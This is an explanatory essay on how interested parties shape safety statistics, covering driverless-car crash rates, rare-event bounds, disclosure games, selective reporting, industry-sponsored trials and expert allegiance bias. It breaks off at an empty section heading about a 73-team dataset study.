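# Who produces trustworthy AI safety numbers when developers and their critics both have a stake?

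## What is a safety number, and how can accurate data mislead?

A safety number is a published figure offered as evidence of how safe or dangerous a product is. Examples include crash rates for cars, side-effect rates for medicines and estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. Regulators use these figures to decide what may go on sale, courts use them to assign blame, and ordinary people use them to decide whether to ride in a car or take a medicine.

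Many safety numbers come from people with a stake in the answer. The developer, the company that makes the product, usually holds the data and wants the product to look safe. A critic is anyone who gains money, reputation or support for a cause if the product looks dangerous. Critics include campaign groups, competing firms, people suing the company and some researchers. Independent analysts neither make the product nor campaign against it, but each still has to show how independent it is.

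### The parts of a crash rate

Driverless cars are a convenient first case because they log their miles and their crashes leave records. A crash rate has five parts. The event is the thing counted. The severity threshold determines which events are serious enough to count. Exposure is the amount of use during which the events occur, such as miles driven (or, for other products, patients treated or conversations held). The comparator is the group or rate people judge the product against, such as human drivers in the same city. The margin of error is the range of true rates that could plausibly have produced the count, allowing for chance.

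Each part involves a choice that matters more than one might expect. *RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025), a set of recommendations for studies of driverless fleets, gives real examples. The lead author works for Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, and the others came from Waymo, other developers, insurers and research institutes. When they wrote it, the US road-safety regulator required operators of driverless cars to report crashes with any property damage. Human drivers had no comparable requirement. Police hear of fewer than half of the human crashes that cause injury or damage, and they miss about a third of those that cause injury. In one study of Waymo's cars, 48% of the crashes changed the car's speed by an estimated 1 mph or less.

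Even an event that sounds objective, such as a tow after a crash, can indicate different levels of severity for driverless cars and human drivers. A driverless car may need a tow after a light knock that damages a sensor, when a person would have driven home after the same knock.

An invented example shows how much one choice can change a headline figure. A fleet of driverless taxis drives 10 million miles in one city in a year and has 60 crashes, including minor bumps against a kerb. Police file reports on 24 of them. Human drivers on the same streets have 3.0 police-reported crashes per million miles, or an estimated 7.5 when unreported crashes are included, based on a good survey.

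| Crashes per million miles (invented) | Driverless taxis | Human drivers, same streets |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported only | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| All crashes | 6.0 | 7.5 |

The company's press office compares the figures in the top row and announces that its taxis have 20% fewer crashes than human drivers. A campaign group divides the taxis' 60 crashes by 10 million miles to get 6.0 per million miles, looks up the police figure of 3.0 for humans, and announces that the taxis crash twice as often as people do. Both sides agree on the fleet, the crashes and the miles, and all their figures are accurate. Their conclusions differ only because the campaigners used two severity thresholds, counting every crash for the taxis but only police-reported crashes for the humans. Using the same threshold for both shows 20% fewer crashes for the taxis in either row.

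The company's headline is also weak because 24 crashes is a small count. A fleet with 24 crashes in 10 million miles could have a true rate anywhere from about 1.5 to 3.6 per million (the 95% interval), which includes the human rate of 3.0. So the year's record does not establish whether the taxis are safer or more dangerous than human drivers. The press office could also make the taxis look better by changing the comparison group. Suppose human drivers downtown have 4.8 police-reported crashes per million miles. "Half the crash rate of downtown drivers" would also be accurate, but it would be nearly meaningless if the taxis do only a little of their driving there.

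*Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all Waymo employees, describes a driverless service in San Francisco that began in areas where human drivers crash less than the county average. After its commercial launch, the cars moved into denser districts, and the human crash rate for the places they drove rose to more than 30% above that average. Compared with the county average, the same quality of driving would have looked good at first and poor later.

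*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a general fault in how people use data from deployed AI systems. A record can capture exactly the events it was built to capture and still not support the claim someone bases on it. One of its examples is California's disengagement reports, in which companies testing self-driving cars list each time the automation gave up control or a human took over. The reports describe each company's own testing, and California's motor-vehicle department does not present them as a ranking. A low count may mean a better car or just an easier route. Federal crash reports don't include mileage, and a company that doubles its fleet will roughly double its crashes even if its cars drive no worse. Better recording can also make a firm look worse, since a firm whose sensors catch every scrape will have more to report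 than one that misses some.

### Why rare harms need so much exposure

The margin of error is easiest to miss when the count is zero. Suppose a company gives a new medicine to 3,000 people and none of them suffers liver failure. The true risk could be zero, or it could be small enough that all 3,000 people avoided liver failure by luck. By the rule of three, if no events occur in n trials, the upper 95% bound on the risk is about 3/n, which is 1 in 1,000 here.

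The rule follows from the chance that all n patients escape. If each runs a risk p, that chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, pn must be about 3, so the bound is about 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* presented the rule to surgeons, who may take a run of trouble-free operations as proof that a technique is safe. It drew on the statistician Hanley's 1983 paper "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?". The rule also assumes that someone looked for harm. A trial that never tests liver function, for example, will miss most liver problems. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that reports no harms to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients took part and for how long.

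The opposite error is to read the ceiling as an estimate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, under regulatory guidance, drug-safety staff should use 3/n to assign a frequency to some side effects that surfaced only after approval, which can make a side effect look more common than it is. If a trial of 3,000 people finds no cases, a developer can truthfully report that result, and a critic can truthfully warn that the risk could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

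*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, applies this to cars. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without killing anyone. The formula is n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where n is the number of miles, C is the confidence wanted and R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death. The rule of three gives the same figure (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report, the requirement falls to about 250 million miles.

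That calculation assumes a perfect record, which no fleet will keep forever. Once deaths occur, the death rate has to be estimated, and the precision of the estimate depends on the number of deaths. The relative error on a count of x is roughly 1.96/√x, so estimating the rate to within 20% takes 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that, at the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Showing that the cars are 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. If the cars are only 5% better, it takes 215 billion miles.

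Measuring changes in more common harms takes far fewer miles. The same 20% improvement would show up after 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. Evidence about minor crashes therefore arrives years before evidence about deaths. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues warn against casually using the former as a substitute for the latter, because low-speed bumps and fatal crashes may have different causes.

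Accumulating the mileage depends more on fleet size than on time. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that 10,000 cars could cover in six weeks the distance that would take 100 cars more than 12 years. But a company with 10,000 cars on the road has already deployed its product. Strong evidence about the worst outcomes tends to come after the public has been exposed to the risk, and the companies with the largest fleets get it first.

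### Selective reporting and conflict of interest

Accurate data can also mislead through selective reporting, which means publishing the results that suit the source and leaving out the rest. According to Dwan, Williamson and colleagues (2013), in *Guidance to detect, evaluate and prevent the problem of selective reporting*, the bias arises when the results themselves determine which outcomes or analyses are reported. Leaving something out for lack of space, before anyone has seen the data, does not create this bias. In medical trials, researchers may drop an outcome they had promised to report, make a secondary outcome the primary one, or change the date at which they measure an outcome, as *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* describes.

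Accurate data can mislead when an analyst can choose among many ways to divide them. If a fleet is exactly as safe as the human drivers around it, and an analyst divides its record in twenty independent ways, such as by weather, hour or type of junction, there is about a 40% chance that at least one cut will make the fleet look significantly safer than humans at the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. There is the same chance that at least one will make it look significantly more dangerous. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues note that this risk grows as data accumulate, because there are more cuts to try, and that the choice of start and end dates can also sway the result. They add that repeated analysis should in time bring each estimate closer to its true value, though this helps readers only if somebody keeps publishing the repeated analyses.

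The US National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. The conflict lies in the source's situation, so it exists whether or not it affects what the source publishes, and pointing it out is not an accusation. For a researcher, the primary interest is valid research, and secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, but the National Academies say it is not necessarily more corrupting than the others. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *conflict of interest* entry adds ideological interests, which brings in campaigners who earn nothing from their cause.

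The stakes of the main parties run roughly as follows.

| Party | What it may gain if the product looks safe | What it may gain if the product looks dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Sales, investment, quicker approval, a defence in court | Occasionally, a name for candour or rules that smaller firms cannot meet |
| Campaigners | Earlier access, for patient groups that want a drug approved | Donations, members, press attention, progress for the cause |
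| Litigants | For defendants, dismissal or a cheaper settlement | For claimants and their lawyers, damages |
| Rivals | Public trust in a technology they also sell | Customers who switch |
| Insurers | A new market to cover | Grounds for higher premiums |
| Regulators | Vindication of past approvals | A case for more powers and staff, and cover against later blame |
| Evaluators | Repeat contracts and continued access | Attention, publications, demand for more evaluation |

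Insurers are a partial exception, at least when they set prices. An insurer that underestimates a risk pays out more than it collects, and one that overestimates it loses customers to competitors. The incentive to be accurate is weaker for figures an insurer issues to the press. Evaluators have mixed incentives, and their ties to developers can be ordinary. For example, RAND produced a later framework for measuring the safety of automated vehicles after Uber's self-driving unit asked it for help in 2017. The request does not discredit the framework, but a reader would want to know about it.

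### Motivated, wrong or uncheckable

People can ask whether the source of a safety number has a stake in it, whether the number is wrong, and whether anyone can check it. They often answer one question and believe they have answered another. Funding and ties help answer the first, the data and arithmetic the second, and access the third.

A dispute over units shows that a party with a stake can still be right. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues complain that several studies compared driverless fleets' rates, which count crashed vehicles, with ready-made national statistics, which count crashes. The mistake makes human drivers look safer than they are, so Waymo gains if readers accept the complaint. But the complaint is correct, as anyone can check, because a collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Nationally, the human crashed-vehicle rate is 1.8 times the crash rate,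 according to Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues. The researchers who made the error may have had no stake. Waymo's staff suspect that they chose the national figures partly because the source was credible and independent.

A publisher's motive matters most when outsiders cannot check its numbers. If a company announces a crash rate but keeps its mileage private, the rate may be accurate, but no outsider can verify it. Experts with a conflict of interest sometimes ask people to judge their results and ignore their finances. The National Academies reply that most of the people affected cannot judge the results, and that those who can may do so only after the harm has occurred. Excluding interested parties would not solve the problem because, as Lin and colleagues observe, a system's operator often holds the only full record of its use and failures, and many systems could not be rigorously evaluated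 without the operator's help.

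## Does a contest between two motivated sides bring out the truth?

When interested parties hold much of the evidence and nobody can do without them, one response is to let them argue against each other and hope that the truth comes out. Courts work this way, and Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) point out in *Competition in Persuasion* that the same hope lies behind protections for free speech and a free press. Economists have spent some four decades studying when this hope is justified. A contest can bring out all the relevant evidence if both sides have access to it, readers can check what each side publishes, and the two sides want readers to believe different things. Disputes over safety numbers often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

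### Reading silence

The oldest result, from Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), needs only one motivated party. A salesman can report or conceal any fact about his product but cannot misreport one, perhaps because buyers can test the product or the law punishes false advertising. Economists call the outcome unravelling.

Five imaginary taxi firms have crash rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per million miles. Readers know these rates but not which firm has which. If every firm stays silent, readers assume each firm's rate is the average, 3, so the firms at 1 and 2 gain by publishing. The silent firms now average 4, so the firm at 3 gains by publishing too. The remaining two average 4.5, so the firm at 4 publishes, and readers can deduce that the last firm's rate is 5. Under what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", readers assume that a firm withholds only very unfavourable information, and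 the firm's best reply is to disclose everything.

Milgrom's argument requires that disclosure costs nothing and that the reader can tell when the seller is withholding something. The second condition can easily fail. Suppose each of the five firms has only an even chance of having measured its crash rate. A silent firm may then be hiding a bad figure or may have no figure. If the firms at 4 and 5 have measured their rates, they can stay silent and look the same as firms that never measured. A reader who reasons perfectly will put a silent firm's rate at about 3.4, so the worst firm can appear much safer than it is without lying. A drug company that never tested for liver damage likewise has nothing to withhold. Unravelling also gives firms a reason not to measure, unless readers know which measurements a competent firm would have made.

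People are less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple laboratory game in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about withheld information, at least without repeated feedback on their mistakes. Senders guessed fairly accurately, on average, how receivers would act, and they withheld more when they expected to get away with it. Someone who buys one car or takes one course of medicine gets little of the feedback that might make them more sceptical.

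### Adding an opponent

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want. The decision-maker's scepticism alone can then force disclosure. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally sufficient. It helps most when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because the decision-maker then needs less knowledge and sophistication.

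Suppose a fleet's true crash rate is 3. If readers believe it is 4, the company gains by proving them wrong, and if they believe it is 2, the campaigners do. One side therefore wants to correct readers whichever way they err. Gentzkow and Kamenica conclude more generally that all the information is revealed if, for every possible truth, some party wants that truth known.

But wanting to correct an error is not the same as being able to. Federal crash reports leave out mileage, so a critic who has only those reports cannot prove that a company's published rate is too low. The critic can stay quiet or publish an estimate that nobody can verify, and neither corrects the reader. When one side holds the data, errors that favour the other side get corrected and errors in its own favour survive. (How much outsiders can recover from a company's records is a question for later.)

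The condition also fails when two sides that disagree on most questions both gain from the same exaggeration. An AI company may tell investors that its new model is powerful enough to transform an industry, while a campaign group tells donors that it is dangerously powerful. If the model is mediocre, neither has a reason to prove it. Similarly, a drug company and a patients' charity may both benefit from a high estimate of how many people have a disease.

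Those arguments take the evidence as given, but somebody has to look for it, which takes time and money. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked whom a decision-maker should hire to do this. They assume that the decision-maker cannot see how hard an investigator works and can tie pay only to the eventual decision. Under those assumptions, two advocates with opposed interests either produce more information than one neutral investigator or cost less.

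Bias can help because, when pay depends on the decision, it is easier to reward an advocate for searching than a lone investigator who covers both sides. A regulator, for example, might restrict a drug if there is evidence only of harm, promote it if there is evidence only of benefit, and otherwise leave the rules alone. A lone investigator who searches thoroughly and finds evidence of both leaves the rules unchanged, as does one who does no work, so pay tied to the decision would reward them equally. An investigator who has already found harm, and who earns a bonus if the rules change, also has a reason not to look for benefits, because finding some would keep the rules as they are. An advocate's evidence always pushes the decision her way, whatever her opponent finds, so a bonus for winning gives her a reason to keep searching.

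This is a good argument for adversarial courts but a weaker one for public arguments about safety. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the decision-maker hires both advocates and sets their pay. Nobody does that for a carmaker and a road-safety charity, and one may be able to afford a hundred analysts and the other only two. The advocates' advantage is also relative to a neutral investigator whose effort nobody can observe. If a regulator can inspect the investigator's protocol and records, and pay for thoroughness directly, much of that advantage disappears.

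Hyun Song Shin's 1998 model, as Gentzkow and Kamenica describe it, seems to favor a contest even more strongly. In the model, two opposed advocates who can each prove what they found always generate more information than the decision-maker would get by looking at a single piece of evidence directly. But the advocates have two independent pieces of evidence between them, while the decision-maker investigating alone has one. A company and a critic who argue over a single set of crash records share only one.

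### When competitors gain by saying less

More competition can even reduce what the public learns. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for any patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if its chance of working well is above 50%. Each company chooses whether to run an informative trial of its own drug and publish the result. The table gives each company's share of all patients.

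| | Company B stays silent | Company B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A stays silent** | A 25%, B 25% | A 40%, B 20% |
| **Company A reveals** | A 20%, B 40% | A 34%, B 34% |

Both companies would do better if both revealed, because the cautious patients would start buying, so a cartel would tell the public more than these competitors do. But each company does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. If A alone reveals, the patients for whom its drug fails go to B, whose drug might still work for them. So both stay silent, and the cautious half of the patients buy neither drug.

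The outcome changes if each company can test its rival's drug. Each would then be willing to publish the results for the other's drug, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise this into a condition they call "Blackwell-connected", which holds if each party could produce alone any more informative outcome that all the parties could produce together. Under this condition, competition never leaves the public less informed than collusion would, whatever the parties want. If the condition fails, competition leaves the public less informed than collusion for some preferences the parties might have.

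In most safety disputes, one side can't produce the evidence that the other can. A campaign group can't run a trial on a drug it doesn't have, or recompute a crash rate from logs it has never seen. Gentzkow and Kamenica acknowledge that their theorem also assumes tests cost nothing, everyone sees the results, and all parties act at the same time. If the parties act in turn, each may keep quiet for fear of provoking further revelations. For example, two driverless-taxi firms with the same fault might each avoid exposing the other because the other could respond in kind. The model also assumes that readers have unlimited time, so neither side can bury the other's evidence in useless messages.

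In Gentzkow and Kamenica's 2015 version of the paper, every party can run any test it likes. In that case, more competition never makes the set of possible outcomes less informative, and if the parties' interests are exactly opposed, it can make them reveal the whole truth. They add that even then, competition can leave the audience worse off, because the parties may settle on revealing the wrong things.

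### The best of many results

In all these models the parties choose what to reveal, but the most common way to skew a number is to run several analyses and show the best one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) models a researcher who privately collects *k* results and shows an evaluator only the *n* most favourable. The evaluator then makes a decision, such as whether to approve a treatment.

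In the simplest case, the researcher reports only the best of *k* independent results. If a single result falls below some value *x* with probability F(*x*), the best of *k* falls below it with probability F(*x*)ᵏ, because all *k* must, so the reported figure tends to rise with *k*. With normally distributed noise, the best of 5 results is on average 1.16 standard errors above the truth, the best of 10 is 1.54 above, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above. With 20 results to choose from, a product with no benefit will typically look nearly significant.

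Di Tillio and colleagues show that selection can help the evaluator. If the noise is bell-shaped and the evaluator knows that the researcher picked the best of 10 results, the evaluator can subtract 1.54 standard errors to correct for this. The corrected result has a spread of about 0.59 standard errors, compared with 1 for a single random result, because the best of 10 draws varies less from one batch to the next than a lone draw does. The average of all 10 would be better still, with a spread of 0.32. The benefit of selection also depends on the shape of the noise. If results have a long upper tail of lucky flukes, as in an exponential distribution, the best of many mostly measures luck, and selection harms even an evaluator who knows about it.

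The correction depends on knowing *k*, and outsiders rarely do. A reader who can't tell whether a company ran one analysis or twenty doesn't know whether to subtract nothing or 1.87 standard errors. Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about *k* tends to hurt the evaluator, though a selected result can still be better than a random one. The number of analyses tried is therefore nearly as useful to a reader as the result itself, whether the result comes from a developer or a critic.

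*Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment, based on an earlier version of the model, in which people played the researcher and the evaluator. Participants playing the researcher selected results much as the theory predicts, but the evaluators departed from it significantly. These researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

Selection can also start before there are any results. In a medical trial, staff who can guess which treatment the next patient will get may steer healthier patients towards the new drug. In slides from 2017, Di Tillio and colleagues cite a 1995 finding that failing to conceal the allocation can inflate treatment effects by as much as 41%. Seeing every analysis of such a trial wouldn't remove this bias, because they all use the same data.

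### How much is a favourable report worth?

A reader who can't see the data can still ask how likely the source would have been to publish this report if it were false. Bayes' rule uses the answer to update the reader's odds that the product is safe, multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing this report if the product is safe divided by the chance of seeing it if the product is dangerous.

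Suppose a reader thinks a company's safety claim is 50% likely to be true, and the company would publish a favourable report nine times in ten whether or not the claim is true. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the reader's estimate should stay at 50% after seeing the report. Milgrom calls such news neutral because it is equally likely in every state of the world.

A company's report against its own interest is informative only if the company is more likely to publish one when the product really is dangerous. If the same company publishes bad news one time in ten whatever the truth, the likelihood ratio is again 1, and an unfavourable report is uninformative even though it is rare. The table therefore adds two companies that respond somewhat to the facts but still publish favourable reports nine times in ten on average. It also adds an accurate neutral tester for comparison.

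| Source (invented) | Favourable report if safe | Favourable report if dangerous | Belief in safety after a favourable report | Belief in safety after an unfavourable report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that ignores the truth | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Company that responds slightly | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| Company that responds more | 99% | 81% | 55% | 5% |
| Accurate neutral tester | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

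For the company that responds slightly, good news moves the reader by 3 points and bad news by 25. This difference is unavoidable because a reader who reasons correctly can't expect, before opening a report, to be moved in either direction on average, so nine small increases have to balance one large decrease. The reverse applies to campaigners. An alarming report from a group that nearly always issues them should barely move readers, while a reassuring one should move them a lot.

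More reports help only if they are independent. Ten favourable reports from the company that responds slightly, each on a separate set of data, would take the reader from 50% to about 75%, while ten press releases about one set of data should take them only to 53%.

The hard part in practice is deciding whether a report goes against its source's interest. A company that reports an injury because the law requires it hasn't chosen to disclose it. An AI developer that announces a frightening capability may be warning the public, advertising, or both. The calculation also considers only whether a report is favourable or not. If the report includes individual-level data that others can reanalyse, readers can judge the data directly, and the source's habits matter much less.

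### Partisan readers

The readers discussed so far were impartial, if sometimes gullible. Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested what happens when readers take sides in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017). They gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results from a fictional study. Some were told that the table showed whether rashes got better or worse in a study of a skin cream, while others were told that the same numbers showed whether crime rose or fell in cities that had or hadn't banned concealed handguns.

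The task is harder than it looks, as a gun-control version in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024) shows. Among cities with gun control, crime rose in 223 and fell in 75. Among cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. The cities with gun control did better, because crime rose in 75% of them and in 84% of the others. But people tend to compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control raises crime, which is the same kind of mistake as comparing crash counts without dividing by miles.

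In Kahan and colleagues' experiment, 59% of people misread a table of data. When the table was about a skin cream, people who scored higher on a numeracy test did better, and 75% of the top tenth were right. Only 57% of the top tenth were right when it was about a handgun ban, because numeracy then helped mainly when the correct answer suited the person's politics. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly if the data favoured their side than if it contradicted their side. The gap was 25 points among less numerate partisans. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled reasoners reserve their effort for unwelcome results, and that greater skill therefore makes people more polarised.

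That finding has mostly failed to replicate. If it were right, there would be little hope of settling disputes over risk through better statistical education. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people favoured congenial answers but did not find that numeracy made this worse. A guest post for the Cultural Cognition Project (2017), on Kahan's own site, questioned whether their study was a convincing replication. By 2023, one independent team had reproduced the effect (in Australia), six had failed to, and three had mixed results, according to Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*.

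The original researchers had objected that the failed replications used small, unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a representative American panel, which one of the original researchers agreed was good enough. They also registered their analysis in advance. Across five topics, including gun control, people were 9.3 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people were more accurate whichever side the answer favoured, and numeracy did not widen the gap. On gun control alone, less numerate people showed the larger bias, the opposite of the original finding, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

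That is the strongest single test so far. A later climate study, *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, also found motivated reasoning but was inconclusive on whether numeracy changes the direction of the bias. The philosophy paper *Where is the motivation in motivated numeracy* (2024) argues that even if the effect is real, the mechanism Kahan describes involves motivation to reason, not motivated reasoning. It may be sensible to check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one.

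The finding that has held up is modest. Readers lean towards the answer their side prefers, by about 9 points in the best study, and people who are good with numbers still read the evidence better than people who aren't. So in a contest between a developer and its critics, some readers may keep believing a misleading figure after an opponent has refuted it, but refuting it is still worthwhile.

### Splitting the difference

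Averaging a low figure from the company and a high one from its critics gives the true value only if the two sides are biased by equal amounts in opposite directions. Suppose the company's figure is the true value minus a bias *a*, and the critics' figure is the true value plus a bias *b*. The average is then the true value plus (*b* − *a*)/2. Averaging does reduce random error, because independent mistakes partly cancel, but it has no such effect on bias. If both sides are biased in the same direction, the true value lies outside the range between their figures.

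In the invented taxi dispute, the midpoint between the company's "20% fewer crashes" and the campaigners' "twice as many" is 40% more crashes than human drivers have. The campaigners' figure came from mismatched severity thresholds, so that compromise would have been badly wrong, though it would have looked more responsible than either original figure.

The choice of average also matters, and a reader can't tell from the two sides' estimates alone which average to use. If one side puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a million and the other at 1 in 10, the ordinary average is about 1 in 20, which is close to the pessimist's view. The geometric average, which is halfway between the two estimates in orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 3,200.

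Splitting the difference also rewards whoever exaggerates more. If readers take the midpoint, a campaign group that raises its estimate from 6 crashes per million miles to 10 raises the public's estimate by 2, and the company has the same reason to understate its own figure. Readers usually learn more by finding out why the two numbers differ, whether because of the comparator, the severity threshold or which miles were counted. Opponents who agree on those choices before they see any results, as in an adversarial collaboration, leave much less room for exaggeration.

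## How far do money and belief shift an analyst's results?

Researchers can calculate in theory how far an analyst could move a figure by running many analyses and publishing the most favorable one. It is harder to measure how far real analysts do this, because nobody can observe what the same person would have found with a different funder or different politics. Researchers have compared company-funded studies with other studies, misled experts about which side had hired them, and given the same dataset to many teams whose opinions were on record. Results differ measurably with funding and with allegiance to a client, but the evidence on belief is disputed.

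### Trials that companies pay for

The standard summary for medicines is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and four colleagues wrote in 2017 for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The review pooled 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

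| Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

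A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of every 100 trials with other funding favoured the product, about 64 of every 100 industry trials would. The row on harms matters most for safety numbers, but its estimate is the weakest. Its interval means industry studies could be anywhere from about a third less likely to almost three times as likely to report favourable results on harms. So the well-known sponsorship effect concerns whether products work, and this review leaves open whether sponsors also shift side-effect rates.

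Lundh and colleagues found that industry trials did as well as other trials on standard risk-of-bias measures, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The measures also cover, among other things, whether treatments were assigned by chance, whether patients dropped out, and whether the researchers reported the outcomes they had promised.

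A sponsor can shift a trial's result a lot by choosing its question, and the scores miss this because they measure only how well the trial answered that question. Suppose a new painkiller relieves 50% of patients, a sugar pill relieves 30% and the best existing painkiller relieves 55%. A trial against the sugar pill and a trial against the existing painkiller could both get perfect scores, even though the new drug would look 20 points better in the first and 5 points worse in the second.

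Some of the gap probably has innocent causes. Companies pay for large trials of drugs that did well in small ones, so their trials should succeed more often than those of a public funder trying an old drug on a new disease. A company may also compare its drug with a placebo because a regulator asked it to. Nobody assigns trials to sponsors at random, so differences like these could in principle account for the whole 1.27. Lundh and colleagues write that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which is a stronger claim than this kind of comparison can support.

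But the promising-drug explanation doesn't easily explain head-to-head comparisons. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviewed economic studies of statins, which lower cholesterol. Every company-sponsored study concluded that the sponsor's own statin was good value compared with the alternatives, including competitors' statins. Promise could explain why statins as a class look good, but rival statins can't all be better value than one another, although a few of these conclusions could be true together because prices and patients vary. The explanation also doesn't account for the last row of the table. If a drug really works, its studies should report good results and matching conclusions, but results and conclusions agreed less often in industry studies than in others.

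The gap persists in more recent work. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Highly cited trials are probably more successful than most, which would inflate both figures. The share was 93% where only company analysts had handled the data and 87% elsewhere, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that the important decisions come before there are any data to analyse.

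### Experts who know which side hired them

Trials with different sponsors also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of money. Researchers can isolate it by running an experiment in which they decide who works for whom. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues ran one in 2013 on forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess offenders for the courts (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*).

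The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* describes an experiment that used a sham case review. The researchers offered experienced practitioners a two-day workshop on the tests used to evaluate sexually violent offenders. In exchange, the practitioners agreed to do paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of cases. They came back weeks later, met a real attorney and each scored the files of the same four offenders. Some of the 108 experts believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

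The prosecution's experts tended to give higher risk scores than the defense's. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if neither were biased. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that not every expert showed the bias, and that it was much larger on the more subjective of the two scoring tools.

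Both groups were paid, so their scores differed because of which side had hired them, not because of pay alone. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) lists the likely reasons as feeling part of a team, tunnel vision, and dependence on the client for income, but Murrie's design can't separate their effects. It also compared the two sides only with each other, so it doesn't show which strayed further from the scores a neutral expert would have given.

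Otzipka and Volbert's own experiment found a subtler effect. They gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child sexual abuse case and told each participant that the defence, the victim's side or the court had retained them. Ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly between the groups. But people working for the defence put more stress on evidence that undermined the allegation than people working for the victim's side did. A structured method for weighing rival hypotheses made no significant difference. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier experiments that tried to produce allegiance with letters from the two sides, only one of which succeeded. The 2026 participants worked online for a voucher worth 5 or 7 euros, so they had much less reason to please a client than Murrie's experts did.

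In real cases, experts have often decided which sides they will work for before anyone hires them. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death-penalty cases. About two-thirds would work for anyone. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they were more opposed to the death penalty, averaging 2.0 on a nine-point scale of support, against 3.3 for those who would work for anyone. Nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence. The defence-only group had just 18 people, but similar self-selection is plausible well beyond the courts. A lawyer, company or campaign group can get a sympathetic analyst without influencing anybody, by hiring from those willing to work for it.

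If an analyst's relationship with the client biases the results, changing that relationship should reduce the bias. Economists tested this in a field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

### One dataset, 73 teams

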